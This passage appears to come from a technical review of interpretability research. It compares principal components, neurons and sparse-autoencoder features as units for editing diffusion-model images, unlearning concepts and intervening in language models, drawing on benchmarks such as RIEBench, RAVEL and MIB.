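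PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, while the Jacobian method ranks them by how much a unit change affects the output. Either method can miss the direction whose ordinary variation affects the image most. Suppose activations vary by 3 units along direction a, 1 unit along b and 0.01 units along c, and each unit changes the output by 0.1, 1 and 5 respectively. Ordinary variation then changes the output by 0.3 along a, 1 along b and 0.05 along c. PCA ranks a first despite its smaller effect than b, and the Jacobian method ranks c first although activations barely vary along it.

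In the portraits, the Jacobian directions opened and closed the eyes or mouth and raised the eyebrows. A direction found for one face usually had a similar effect on others. These directions are better for local editing than PCA's, but the method does not ensure that they change only the target region. When the output is masked to the eyes, the method selects directions by how much they change the eyes and ignores changes elsewhere. A stricter version would also penalise changes outside the mask.

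*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) instead looks for changes to the noisy image that have a large effect in h-space. These directions also start out specific to one image. According to Zhang and colleagues, averaging them into a direction for all images fails for many interesting attributes.

### Principal components in Stable Diffusion

PCA looks much less promising in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, where Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) used it as one of the baselines for their own method, Conceptor. Conceptor explains what Stable Diffusion 2.1 associates with a prompt by finding a weighted mixture of words that reproduces the model's images. For "a president", the words include the names of several American presidents. They tested Conceptor on 188 concepts, from "frog" to "medieval village life".

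For each concept, they generated 100 images, collected U-Net activations at different denoising steps and computed 50 principal components. They then generated new images while replacing the activations with reconstructions from those components. If the components capture the concept, the new images should resemble the ones Stable Diffusion normally makes from the same noise.

| Method | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | Perceptual distance (lower is better) | FID over all concepts (lower is better) |
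|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| K-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |

PCA scored best of the three methods that decompose activations, but these scores are for all 50 components together. Components can preserve information well and still be hard to understand, as in the image classifiers from the earlier human study.

Chefer and colleagues removed principal components one at a time to see what each one meant. They show the effect of removing each of the top five components for four concepts. They judged most of the components hard to interpret, because removing one did not change the images in a coherent way.

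The paper's user study compared lists of words, which PCA doesn't produce, so the verdict on PCA's components is the researchers' own. Participants saw six images of a concept and chose the list that best captured them. Of 160 responses, 70 percent favoured Conceptor's list, 26.9 percent a captioning model's and 3.1 percent one from a method that searches for prompts.

Removing a component is also an unfavourable test. It replaces h with

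h′ = h − (v · (h − μ)) v

which moves every image to the component's average. If a component represented pose perfectly, removing it would turn left-facing heads to the right and right-facing heads to the left, and leave the others alone. Someone looking for the same change in every image would call that incoherent. Haas and colleagues added the same shift to every image, which is a better way to see what a component with two ends does.

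Another possible reason for the different results is that Stable Diffusion learned from far more varied images than a portrait model did. Narrow training data isn't enough to make components interpretable, though. Haas and colleagues also tried PCA on models that generate only churches or only bedrooms, and the components were less interpretable than for faces. They point to the alignment of the portraits, which makes sense given their method. Flattening the grid turns each component into a fixed spatial pattern, which can match the mouth in every aligned portrait but not the door in every church image, because the doors aren't all in the same place.

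Computing components separately for each concept should not have made the edits worse. A portrait model in effect models only one concept, and Elhage and colleagues' work on toy networks suggests that PCA works best on inputs that share the same features.

The choice of layer may matter more. Haas and colleagues used only the bottleneck, whereas Chefer and colleagues also reconstructed what the skip connections carry, including much of the fine detail that the bottleneck leaves out. Also, 100 images per concept is a small sample for estimating 50 components. Two experiments with such different designs can't settle which factor matters most, but alignment is the only one that either paper varied while keeping the method the same.

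### SAE features in h-space

In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on h-space and found that changing one feature at a single denoising step meaningfully changed the image. By contrast, the principal components of Haas and colleagues act at every step. A successful edit at one step shows that a feature can influence the image, but not that it changes only one aspect of the image.

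*CASL* measured side effects, using portraits and an SAE with 65,536 features for the 512 channels of the bottleneck. It used labelled images and CLIP to link each attribute to its most relevant SAE feature. The score for an edit is

EPR = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

where EPR stands for Editing Precision Ratio and classifiers measure the changes. With one feature per attribute, *CASL* had the highest average EPR of the six methods tested on all five attributes. For smiling it scored 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the next best method. The other leads were much smaller, and each average covers only 32 images with widely varying scores. For a big nose the EPR was 1.06, so the nose score changed hardly more than the average score for an unrelated attribute.

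This is weaker evidence for SAE features than it appears, because the edit doesn't add the feature's own direction f_j. The feature's strength determines where and how much to edit, but the direction comes from a second matrix, which *CASL* trained with CLIP to produce the desired attribute. The edit's precision could come mostly from this supervised step. The comparison also doesn't show whether SAE features work better than principal components, because none of the other five methods used PCA.

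*CASL* also tested how well the selected features detect their attributes. A classifier using only the best feature was right 66 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 16 features, accuracy rose to 99 percent for smiling and 82 percent for a big nose. Information about an attribute is therefore spread over several features, even in a dictionary 128 times as wide as the layer. But editing more features at once lowered the EPR for smiling, so not every feature that helps detect a smile can be used to produce a smile cleanly.

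SAEs may make it easier to follow a concept through the generation. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for several U-Net blocks and all denoising steps, so each feature keeps the same dictionary direction throughout. Haas and colleagues, by contrast, had to match principal components by their rank at each step. A feature's meaning may still change between blocks or steps, but its fixed index makes such changes easier to track.

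### PCA and SAE directions for a word in the prompt

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of PCA and SAEs in a diffusion model. It edits the vector that represents one word of the prompt, such as "cat" in "A picture of a cat", rather than h-space. It mostly uses SDXL-DMD, a faster version of the text-to-image model SDXL.

The prompt is always the same, so its vector doesn't vary, which leaves PCA nothing to analyse. Skierś and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 images and took pairs of them. For each pair, they calculated how the word's vector would have to change to make the model's prediction for one image more like the other. They then decomposed 10,000 of these changes (strictly, gradients) with either PCA or a TopK SAE. PCA gave 65 to 95 components per word after they dropped those with little variance. The SAE had 1,425 to 1,880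 live features out of 2,048.

The first test of the method used a small model that draws coloured shapes, where the directions controlling colour, size and position were known. Together, the leading components covered 94 to 97 percent of the space spanned by those directions. This doesn't show that each component matched one attribute, since any rotation of the components within the space they span would score equally well.

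In SDXL-DMD, a language model that can read images rated 300 pairs per method on how much various things differed, from 1 to 5:

| What changed | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Target attribute of the concept | 4.76 | 4.79 |
| Composition | 1.89 | 1.62 |
| Background | 1.87 | 1.61 |
| Style | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| Visible flaws | 1.27 | 1.10 |

The rating scale starts at 1, so the SAE directions had roughly a third less effect on composition, background and style than the PCA directions, and the same effect on the target. This modestly favours SAEs. The target was the main difference in 97.7 percent of the SAE pairs and 96.7 percent of the PCA pairs, a gap of three pairs. The target ratings are close to the maximum, so they might not show a difference in edit strength. In a separate test at a very high strength, PCA directions changed the images slightly more.

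The main experiments added random combinations of three directions, so they can show whether the variation stays on the cat and away from the background, but not whether one direction changes only the cat's fur. A set of polysemantic directions could do well as long as everything they changed belonged to the cat.

SAE directions also restored variety better than principal components. SDXL-DMD produces less varied images than SDXL, and random combinations of SAE directions brought its images closer to SDXL's for all five words tested. For "dog", the FID fell from 50.25 to 25.13 with the SAE and to 32.95 with PCA. For "car", the two were almost equal. Skierś and colleagues suggest that the SAE places more of its features where variation is common, so picking features at random imitates the model's natural range. Picking components at random ignores how much variance each one explains. Weighting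 them by variance might close some of the gap and would be a simple test of whether the SAE's advantage comes from its directions or from how often each one is used.

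## Transferring features between images in SDXL Turbo

Skierś and colleagues compared SAE directions with principal components but not with neurons. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons by copying each from one image into another while SDXL Turbo generated the second image. In an appendix, they also include principal components, but only to compare what activates them.

### Four blocks and four dictionaries

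SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block's update in turn, looked at how the images changed, and selected the four blocks with the largest effect. Without the "composition" block, objects changed size and position. The "style" block supplied most of the colours and textures, and the "detail" block added small local features. The fourth block, in the middle of the U-Net, had subtle effects that the researchers found hard to describe.

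They then ran the model for a single step on 1.5 million prompts and saved the updates of these four blocks. Each update contains 256 vectors, so each block's SAE had 384 million vectors to train on. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position. Although trained only on single-step data, these SAEs also reconstructed the updates well in four-step generation, so the editing tests use four steps.

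### Turning a bunny into a pig

The editing benchmark is called RIEBench. In one of its examples, the original prompt is "a cute little bunny with big eyes", and the edit prompt replaces the bunny with a pig. The edit has four steps:

1. Generate both images from the same random noise and record the feature strengths in all four blocks.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the area that the pig covers in one image and the area that the bunny covers in the other.
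3. Average each feature's strength over each area and rank the features by how much more they contribute to the pig than to the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny image again from the same noise and prompt. This time, add the top-ranked features where they were active in the pig, and subtract the bottom-ranked ones from the bunny's area.

If s_j is the average strength of feature j in an area, its rank depends on

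γ_j = s_j(pig) / Σ_i s_i(pig) − s_j(bunny) / Σ_i s_i(bunny)

Suppose a snout feature supplies 4 percent of the total strength in the pig and nothing in the bunny. Its score is 0.04, so the edit adds it. A feature for long ears that supplies 3 percent in the bunny and nothing in the pig scores −0.03, so the edit subtracts it. A feature for big eyes is about equally strong in both animals, so it scores close to zero and the edit leaves it unchanged.

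Surkov and colleagues varied the number of features and the strength of the edit. Each time, they measured LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the edited image and the original that is zero if they are identical, and the CLIP similarity between the edited image and the edit prompt.

Even a good edit increases the LPIPS distance somewhat, because a pig doesn't look like a bunny. If the edit also changes the meadow, the distance grows further while the image gets no closer to the prompt. So at a given LPIPS distance, a higher CLIP similarity means that more of the change is in the pig. Like the matched edits of Wu and colleagues, this comparison accounts for the size of the edit.

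The prompts come from PIEBench, an existing collection for image editing. Surkov and colleagues checked the candidates by hand and kept only those where both images showed what they should and the segmentation model had marked it correctly. That left 296 examples in nine categories:

| Category | Examples | One of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | bunny to pig |
| Add object | 27 | put flowers in a woman's hair |
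| Delete object | 43 | remove a lion's laptop |
| Change content | 21 | calm woman to laughing woman |
| Change pose | 20 | dog lying down to dog jumping |
| Change colour | 30 | black raven to white raven |
| Change material | 26 | young man to robot |
| Change background | 46 | woods to city |
| Change style | 47 | photograph to pixel art |

### What the transfers achieved

SAE features did better than neurons in every category except deleting objects. They also did better than steering, a simpler method that doesn't use units. Steering adds the pig's whole update to the image and subtracts the bunny's, and its only adjustable setting is strength.

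Unlike the other edits, deletion compares the laptop with the rest of the same image, then subtracts the laptop's features and adds those of the background. The laptop often reappeared elsewhere, which is understandable because the prompt still included a laptop and the edit only affected its original location. The failure reflects the limits of this deletion method more than those of SAE features.

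The alternatives were far from useless. Neurons could produce anything from slight to substantial edits, and Surkov and colleagues call the simple steering method highly effective. As they moved more SAE features at normal strength, the results approached those of steering. This follows from the arithmetic. At a position that lies inside both areas, moving every feature adds

Σ_j (s_j(pig) − s_j(bunny)) f_j = ĥ(pig) − ĥ(bunny)

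which is the steering edit apart from the SAE's reconstruction errors. The advantage of the SAE must therefore come from moving only some of the features. Steering at half strength moves half of everything that differs between the two animals, including differences that have nothing to do with being a pig.

This is good evidence that groups of SAE features can produce one visual change with fewer side effects than transferring the whole update. It is weaker evidence about single features, because most edits transfer many at once. A snout feature that also affects the lighting could work well in a group if another feature offsets the lighting change. The segmentation also reduces side effects for every method by confining edits to the relevant object, except in style edits, which cover the whole image.

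### Whether the neurons had a fair chance

Edits needed many more neurons than SAE features, although each block's 51,200 neurons in principle offer a finer choice of what to move than its 5,120 features. The demonstrations on EPFL's project website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, move between 1 and 64 SAE features, but between 1,000 and 64,000 neurons. Someone who wants to know what an edit did can look through 64 features, but can hardly do the same with thousands of neurons.

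The SAE also has the advantage of covering a block's entire update, including its attention layers' contribution, whereas the neurons come only from the fully connected layers. The word "pig" enters the block through cross-attention, so some of the difference between the two animals may not pass through the neurons that the edit can change.

The neurons also sit in ten successive layers. If an edit adds pig-like activity in the first layer, the later layers may respond by producing more of it themselves, and the edit then adds their share a second time. An SAE feature acts once, at the end of the block. (The same thing can happen between blocks, but there are only four of those.)

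The ranking also differs between features and neurons. SAE directions all have length 1, so a feature's strength equals the size of its contribution to the update. For a neuron, that size is the magnitude of its activation multiplied by the length of its output weights. Surkov and colleagues rescaled the neurons' activations to make the layers comparable, then ranked the neurons by the absolute difference in activation between the two images, because the activations can be negative. They didn't include the output weights, so the ranking may have put neurons with little effect near the top.

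None of this reverses the result, but it makes the size of the SAE's lead hard to interpret. As with FLUX, training an SAE on the neurons' own activations would separate the effect of the type of unit from the effect of its location in the network. Testing the 1,280 coordinates of the update as units would also do this.

### Principal components in the same network

In the appendix, Surkov and colleagues measured the specificity of each unit without editing images. They took ten images at random from the top 5 percent of those that activated the unit and computed their average pairwise CLIP similarity. For comparison, random pairs of images scored 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt scored 0.89.

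| | Composition | Middle | Detail | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Neurons | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 50 principal components | 0.66 | | | |
| 100 principal components | 0.64 | | | |
| 500 principal components | 0.61 | | | |
| All principal components | 0.58 | | | |

In the composition block, SAE features covered 59 percent of the distance from random images to images with the same prompt, compared with 25 percent for neurons and 28 percent for the 50 components (presumably the leading ones). The average over all components was barely above chance. This comparison adds evidence from an image generator to the case for SAE features over principal components from theory and language models, although it covers a single block.

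Theory predicts the decline from 50 components to all of them, and the later components of the galaxy images faded in much the same way. The leading components were about as specific as neurons, so whether components or neurons do better depends on how many components one includes. In the middle block, the SAE beat neurons by only 0.03.

But the test may exaggerate the SAE's lead. A typical SAE feature was active in about 6 percent of random images, so the top 5 percent of those are the most extreme 0.3 percent of all images. A component is positive in roughly half of all images, so the same rule would select the top 2.5 percent. Surkov and colleagues also averaged each unit's activation over the whole image. A component's positive and negative activations can cancel out in that average, while SAE activations are never negative. Taking the same number of top images for every unit, and scoring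 each component's positive and negative activations separately, would address both problems.

RIEBench does not include principal components. Adding them would require running PCA on the same updates as the SAEs, which gives 1,280 components per block. The ranking formula divides by the sum of the strengths, which could be zero or negative for components. One solution is to treat the positive and negative directions of each component as separate units with strengths max(r, 0) and max(−r, 0), where r is the component's reading. One could then keep the 160 strongest units at each position, as the SAE does.

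Scale is a harder problem, because the leading components vary most and ranking by the raw difference would tend to select them even if they had little to do with pigs. Dividing each reading by the component's usual spread avoids this but may select components that hardly affect the image, so it would be best to report both rankings. Moving all the components would reproduce the steering edit exactly, because PCA has no reconstruction error. The comparison would therefore need to test whether moving a few components brings the image closer to the edit prompt than moving a few SAE features does, at the same LPIPS distance.

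*Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), a paper on fluid dynamics, provides a template for such a comparison. It applied the same steering procedure to SAE features, principal components and a network's raw coordinates, so that only the units differed.

RIEBench would also test blocks other than the composition block, the only one where Surkov and colleagues examined principal components. Its edits mostly used features from the detail and style blocks and rarely used any from the composition block.

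### Sensitivity and side effects of SAE features

Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature in the composition block, with labels such as "Indoor plants and greenery". They then generated images from the 100 prompts closest to each description. On average, a feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of its images, ten times as often as in random images, but it covered more than 30 percent of the picture in only 27 percent of its images. Some features may have been inactive because the description was poor or the image didn't follow the prompt, so the true sensitivity could be higher.

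They also strengthened and weakened features and compared how much the image changed where a feature was active and where it was inactive. On a scale with a maximum of 765, a moderate increase in a style feature changed pixels by 69 inside the active area and 22 outside it. For composition features, the figures were 101 and 79. (These figures follow the paper's text. The table's caption reverses the two areas.) Style features can therefore change a texture while leaving most of the picture alone, while composition features tend to change the whole scene, even if only very specific images activate them.

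### Removing a style or an object

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used SAE features for unlearning, which means stopping a generator from producing a particular thing. They worked with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapted to 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They selected features for each style and object with a formula that Surkov and colleagues later adapted for RIEBench. One feature per denoising step was enough for a style, and an object needed 1.9 on average.

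Whenever a selected feature was more active than usual, they multiplied its strength by a negative number. This pushes the activation the opposite way instead of just switching the feature off. The push was much stronger for some objects, such as cats and frogs, than for any style.

They then used classifiers to check whether the concept was gone and whether other concepts remained. The table compares the SAE with whichever of nine other unlearning methods had the best average.

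| | Concept removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, SAE | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Style, best other method | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Object, SAE | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| Object, best other method | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

The results for styles are among the best evidence that changing a single SAE feature can have a specific effect. Removing an object had a less specific effect, since the classifier then recognised the style in only 77 percent of images.

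However, the features had favourable training data, because the SAEs learned from prompts that named the same 50 styles and 20 objects. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, it removed those styles 99.8 percent of the time and the other half 51 percent of the time. An SAE trained on general prompts may not have one feature for each style.

None of the nine competing methods switched off neurons or removed principal components, so the experiment can't show whether SAE features were necessary. A natural comparison would have been to apply the same selection formula to the neurons of the same block. Even randomly chosen SAE features identified objects far better than chance, so a feature that can be used to detect a concept isn't necessarily specific to it.

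Later methods add labels to SAE training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses supervised SAEs to remove concepts, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains its SAE to give different concepts different patterns of active features. The need for such training suggests that ordinary SAE features don't match concepts one to one.

*CASL*, the supervised method for editing portraits, also includes a control for its precision score, in which portraits pass through the model without any edit. This alone changed the classifiers' scores and gave a precision of 0.68 for smiling and 0.77 for looking young. The edits scored 4.47 for smiling, which is far above the control, and 1.82 for looking young, which is much less so. Making the smile stronger barely affected the precision as long as the edit used only one feature.

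### The same feature at different denoising steps

SDXL Turbo generates images in few steps, so researchers can't learn much from it about how a feature's effect changes during generation. Tinaz and colleagues studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using separate SAEs for three stages of generation.

They labelled features by generating images for 40,000 prompts and automatically marking the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active overlapped the object with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. They then used these labels to predict where objects would appear for 5,000 new prompts. At the first denoising step, predictions from the bottleneck had an average IoU of about 0.26, which gives only a rough layout.

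They then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them everywhere else. This worked in the early steps and left other objects in place. In the middle steps it no longer moved anything, although in one case it turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book. In the last steps it changed only small details.

Style features behaved differently. In the early steps, a cartoon feature rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon. In the middle steps, the matching feature gave the image a cartoon look without changing the layout, and at the end it affected only fine texture. A label such as "cartoon" can therefore be accurate at one stage and wrong at another.

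Tinaz and colleagues show these effects only through example images. They did not test neurons or principal components, so it is unclear whether the timing is specific to SAE features. It may well be a property of the generator, in which case any direction for "cartoon" would work best in the middle steps.

### Concept neurons that are really weights

Studies of single neurons in diffusion models have addressed different questions. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they use "neuron" to mean an individual weight in the attention layers. A weight is a fixed part of the network, so it has no activation that could be specific to a cat.

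Their method starts with a few photos of a subject, such as someone's pet, and a loss L that is low when the model can reproduce it. Shrinking a weight θ slightly, to αθ, changes the loss by about

−(1 − α) θ · ∂L/∂θ

so if θ · ∂L/∂θ is positive, shrinking the weight makes the subject easier to generate. Liu and colleagues set the weights that met this test most clearly to zero, and the model produced the subject in new settings. Switching off the weights for a cat and for a wooden pot together produced both in one picture.

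This effect is the reverse of what one would expect from a neuron that represents the cat. Switching off such a neuron should remove the cat, as switching off tree channels removed trees from the images made by Bau and colleagues' GANs. The weights in *Cones* seem to interfere with generating this particular cat. They are evidence that a small change to the network can have a specific result, but not that its neurons are monosemantic.

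### Neurons that trigger memorised images

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied activations in *Finding NeMo*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has memorised some of its training images and reproduces them for certain prompts, whatever the starting noise. Using 500 such prompts, they looked for the neurons responsible in the value layers of cross-attention, which pass on information from the prompt.

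They first switched off neurons with unusually high or low activations for a prompt until the model stopped making nearly the same first prediction from different starting noise. Then they switched the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, leaving off only those that had to stay off to prevent the copying. For prompts that reproduced an exact training image, the median was four neurons. For 28 prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough. For prompts that reproduced only an image's general template, the median was 21, and about a third of these prompts required 50 or more.

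| Exact copies | Similarity to the training image | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons on | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Selected neurons off | 0.09 | 0.31 |

This is a better control than most editing studies have, because it used the same number of random neurons from the same layers. The selected neurons clearly matter for the copying, and the new images still fit their prompts. Switching off as many as 750 of the selected neurons hardly affected image quality on ordinary prompts. Switching off random neurons also had little effect, so this measure may not detect small side effects.

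Even so, the neurons aren't necessarily monosemantic. One was associated with pictures of people and another with podcast covers, and together they accounted for 17 percent of the exactly memorised prompts. Switching off the "people" neuron may stop the model from copying a particular photograph without the neuron being specific to that photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues think that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

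*Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that memorisation has a specific location in the model. Many different text embeddings can make the model reproduce the same image, and can do so through different activations. Pruning methods also identified different weights as responsible, and failed to remove the images without damaging the model's other output. Disabling the neurons found for one prompt may therefore stop that prompt from reproducing an image while other text embeddings still can.

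Another, theoretical reason for caution is that the neurons within an attention head have no privileged basis, because no nonlinearity acts on the separate coordinates of a value layer. A natural unit would therefore be the head rather than any single neuron in it. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) fits this view, since the heads it selected contained 61 percent of the neurons found by Hintersdorf and colleagues' method, and 77 percent of those in the first four layers. But without a privileged basis, a head would usually spread a signal over many neurons, so it is surprising that 28 prompts each depend on just one neuron.

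## Interventions in language models

The image-editing studies rarely compared units under equal conditions. Such comparisons are easier in language models, because after an intervention the model outputs a probability for each possible next word, and researchers often know which word a successful edit should produce.

### Swapping one name for another

Cunningham and colleagues tested SAE features against principal components in the residual stream of Pythia-410M. They used sentences about who received an object. If Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives away a snack, the model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. The researchers tried to turn that prediction into "Vanessa" by activation patching, which copies part of one run of the model into another:

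1. Run the model on a version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob. Record its predictions and the strength of every feature in layer 11.
2. Run the model on the original sentence up to the same layer.
3. Choose a set F of features and give them the strengths they had in the Vanessa sentence.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its predictions with those for the Vanessa sentence.

The third step replaces the activation h at each token with

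h′ = h + Σ_{j∈F} (s̄_j − s_j) f_j

where s_j is the strength of feature j in the original sentence and s̄_j its strength in the Vanessa sentence. The last step uses the KL divergence,

Σ_w p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the probability of the next token w after patching and q(w) its probability in the Vanessa sentence. It is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical.

Cunningham and colleagues used a search over 50 sentences to rank the units by how much each one helped bring the predictions close to the target. They ran the search separately for each kind of unit, so the principal components had their own best order. Even so, it took fewer SAE features than components to bring the predictions equally close to the target, and the total change to the activations was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. Along with the good description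 scores of small dictionaries, this suggests that sparsity itself is useful, and not just having many directions to choose from.

This test is fairer to PCA than the description scores were, because it uses only the difference between two readings. A component's constant activity across tokens and its arbitrary sign therefore don't affect the result.

The SAE's advantage applies only to partial edits. Patching all the principal components reproduces the target predictions exactly, but patching all the SAE features does not, because of reconstruction error, which is worse for the sparser dictionaries. The experiment also tested only one behaviour and did not include neurons. Because the two sentences differ only in a name, it can't show what else a feature does in other kinds of text.

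In a separate case study, Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that responds to apostrophes. This lowered the score of the token "s" the most, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". It also lowered the scores of about 12,000 other tokens at least slightly, so how specific the effect is depends on how small a change one ignores.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

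In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured side effects directly. Their benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent.

Suppose the model Llama 2 7B is completing a sentence about which continent Paris is in. The researchers copy a set of units from a sentence about Tokyo. If these units carry the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If they carry only the continent, the same swap should leave the language spoken in Paris as French. The scores are

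Cause = share of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value

Iso = share of cases in which another attribute keeps its old value

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The table gives the Disentangle score as a percentage, for entities and for prompt wordings that the researchers had held back from training.

| Units | How the units were chosen | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
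| Whole activation | no choice | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Single coordinates | trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS directions | trained directly | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS directions, also trained to avoid side effects | trained directly | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a few perpendicular directions by running the swap during training and adjusting the directions until the swap has the desired effect.

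SAE features scored eight or nine points higher than principal components, but neither did well. Swapping the chosen principal components was no better than swapping the whole activation. An edit that changed nothing would score about 50, with an Iso of 100 percent and a Cause of about zero, and only the DAS directions clearly beat that score in this test.

SAE features scored lower than single coordinates, but the comparison favored coordinates, so it doesn't show that they are better units. For SAE features and principal components, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the attribute and kept the units it gave large weights. For coordinates, they trained a mask, a list of on-off choices, to produce the right answer after the swap. This gave coordinates an advantage, because a unit can help to predict an attribute without helping to change it. The SAE also had to rebuild the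 activation after each swap, which added its reconstruction error to the edit.

Some side effects may not depend on the choice of unit. None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The model itself may link the two attributes, as with GANSpace, where making cars sportier also put them on open roads.

Later studies used the same method to select every type of unit. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, trained masks to select units whose values could be changed to alter the country the model associates with a city without altering the continent, and vice versa. The four public SAEs they tested struggled to match the individual coordinates of the model's activations, and none came close to distributed alignment search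 (DAS).

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, added principal components and larger models. One task uses multiple-choice science questions. The researchers assume that the model first finds the position of the right answer, say third, and then looks up the letter at that position. While the model processes one question, they swap in units from a second question that has different letters and the right answer in a different position. If the units carry the position, the model should give the letter at the new position in the original question. If they carry the letter, it should give the letter of the second question's right answer. Another task is addition, where the researchers look for the carried 1. The table shows the percentage of swaps with the expected result, averaged over layers.

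| What the units should carry | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| Answer letter, Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 |
| Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 |
| Carried one, Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 |

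On the science questions, SAE features did worst in every row, behind both principal components and coordinates. This reverses the order of SAE features and principal components in *RAVEL*, and it is the clearest result against SAE features in this kind of test.

Coordinates do surprisingly well here, given that descriptions of single residual-stream coordinates scored no better than descriptions of random directions. This is probably because a mask can select any number of coordinates, and a large enough set can encode the answer's position even if no coordinate in it is specific to anything. Running the same search on a random rotation of the stream would show whether the coordinates themselves contribute to the result. *MIB* therefore provides strong evidence about which description of an activation is convenient for editing, but weak evidence about whether single units are monosemantic.

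Linear directions may not be the best choice for this purpose. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, among later entries to the same benchmark, methods that used nonlinear functions in training improved the results substantially.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues make the strongest case for neurons as units. They looked for circuits, small sets of units and the connections between them that together account for one behaviour of a model. If a behaviour depends on only a few neurons, a researcher may not need a learned dictionary to explain it.

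The researchers mainly studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder versions put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in a sentence about secretaries near some cars. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

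Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, one holds all the other units at their average activations and measures m(C). Then one does the opposite, holding the circuit at its averages and leaving the rest alone, which gives m(rest). With m(full) for the intact model and m(none) for the model with every unit at its average,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

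completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every unit set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model still gives 2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.5, so units outside the circuit must be able to do much of the same work. Completeness is worth measuring because faithfulness can't detect such duplicates.

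Neurons did poorly on this task in earlier comparisons, which treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons. (An MLP is one of the transformer's small fully connected layers.) The output has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP and got circuits about a hundred times smaller, which closed most of the gap with SAE features.

The rest of the gap came from the way of choosing neurons. Switching off every unit in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate each unit's contribution from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, computes

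score = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v

where v is the unit's activation on the original sentence and v′ its activation on the sentence with the other grammatical number. The average needs several passes through the network (ten in this study) and can still be noisy.

Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching, or RelP, which needs only one backward pass. For each input, it treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, so an activation function such as x · sigmoid(x) becomes x times a constant. Where the network multiplies two signals together, RelP halves the gradient so that it doesn't count their joint contribution twice. These changes affect only the scores, and the researchers tested the circuits on the original model.

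With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, about as good as circuits of SAE features from the MLP outputs. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where it appears in the circuit. RelP improved the SAE circuits only slightly. Neurons also did well when the search used sentences without their singular or plural counterparts, which is closer to how one would study ordinary text.

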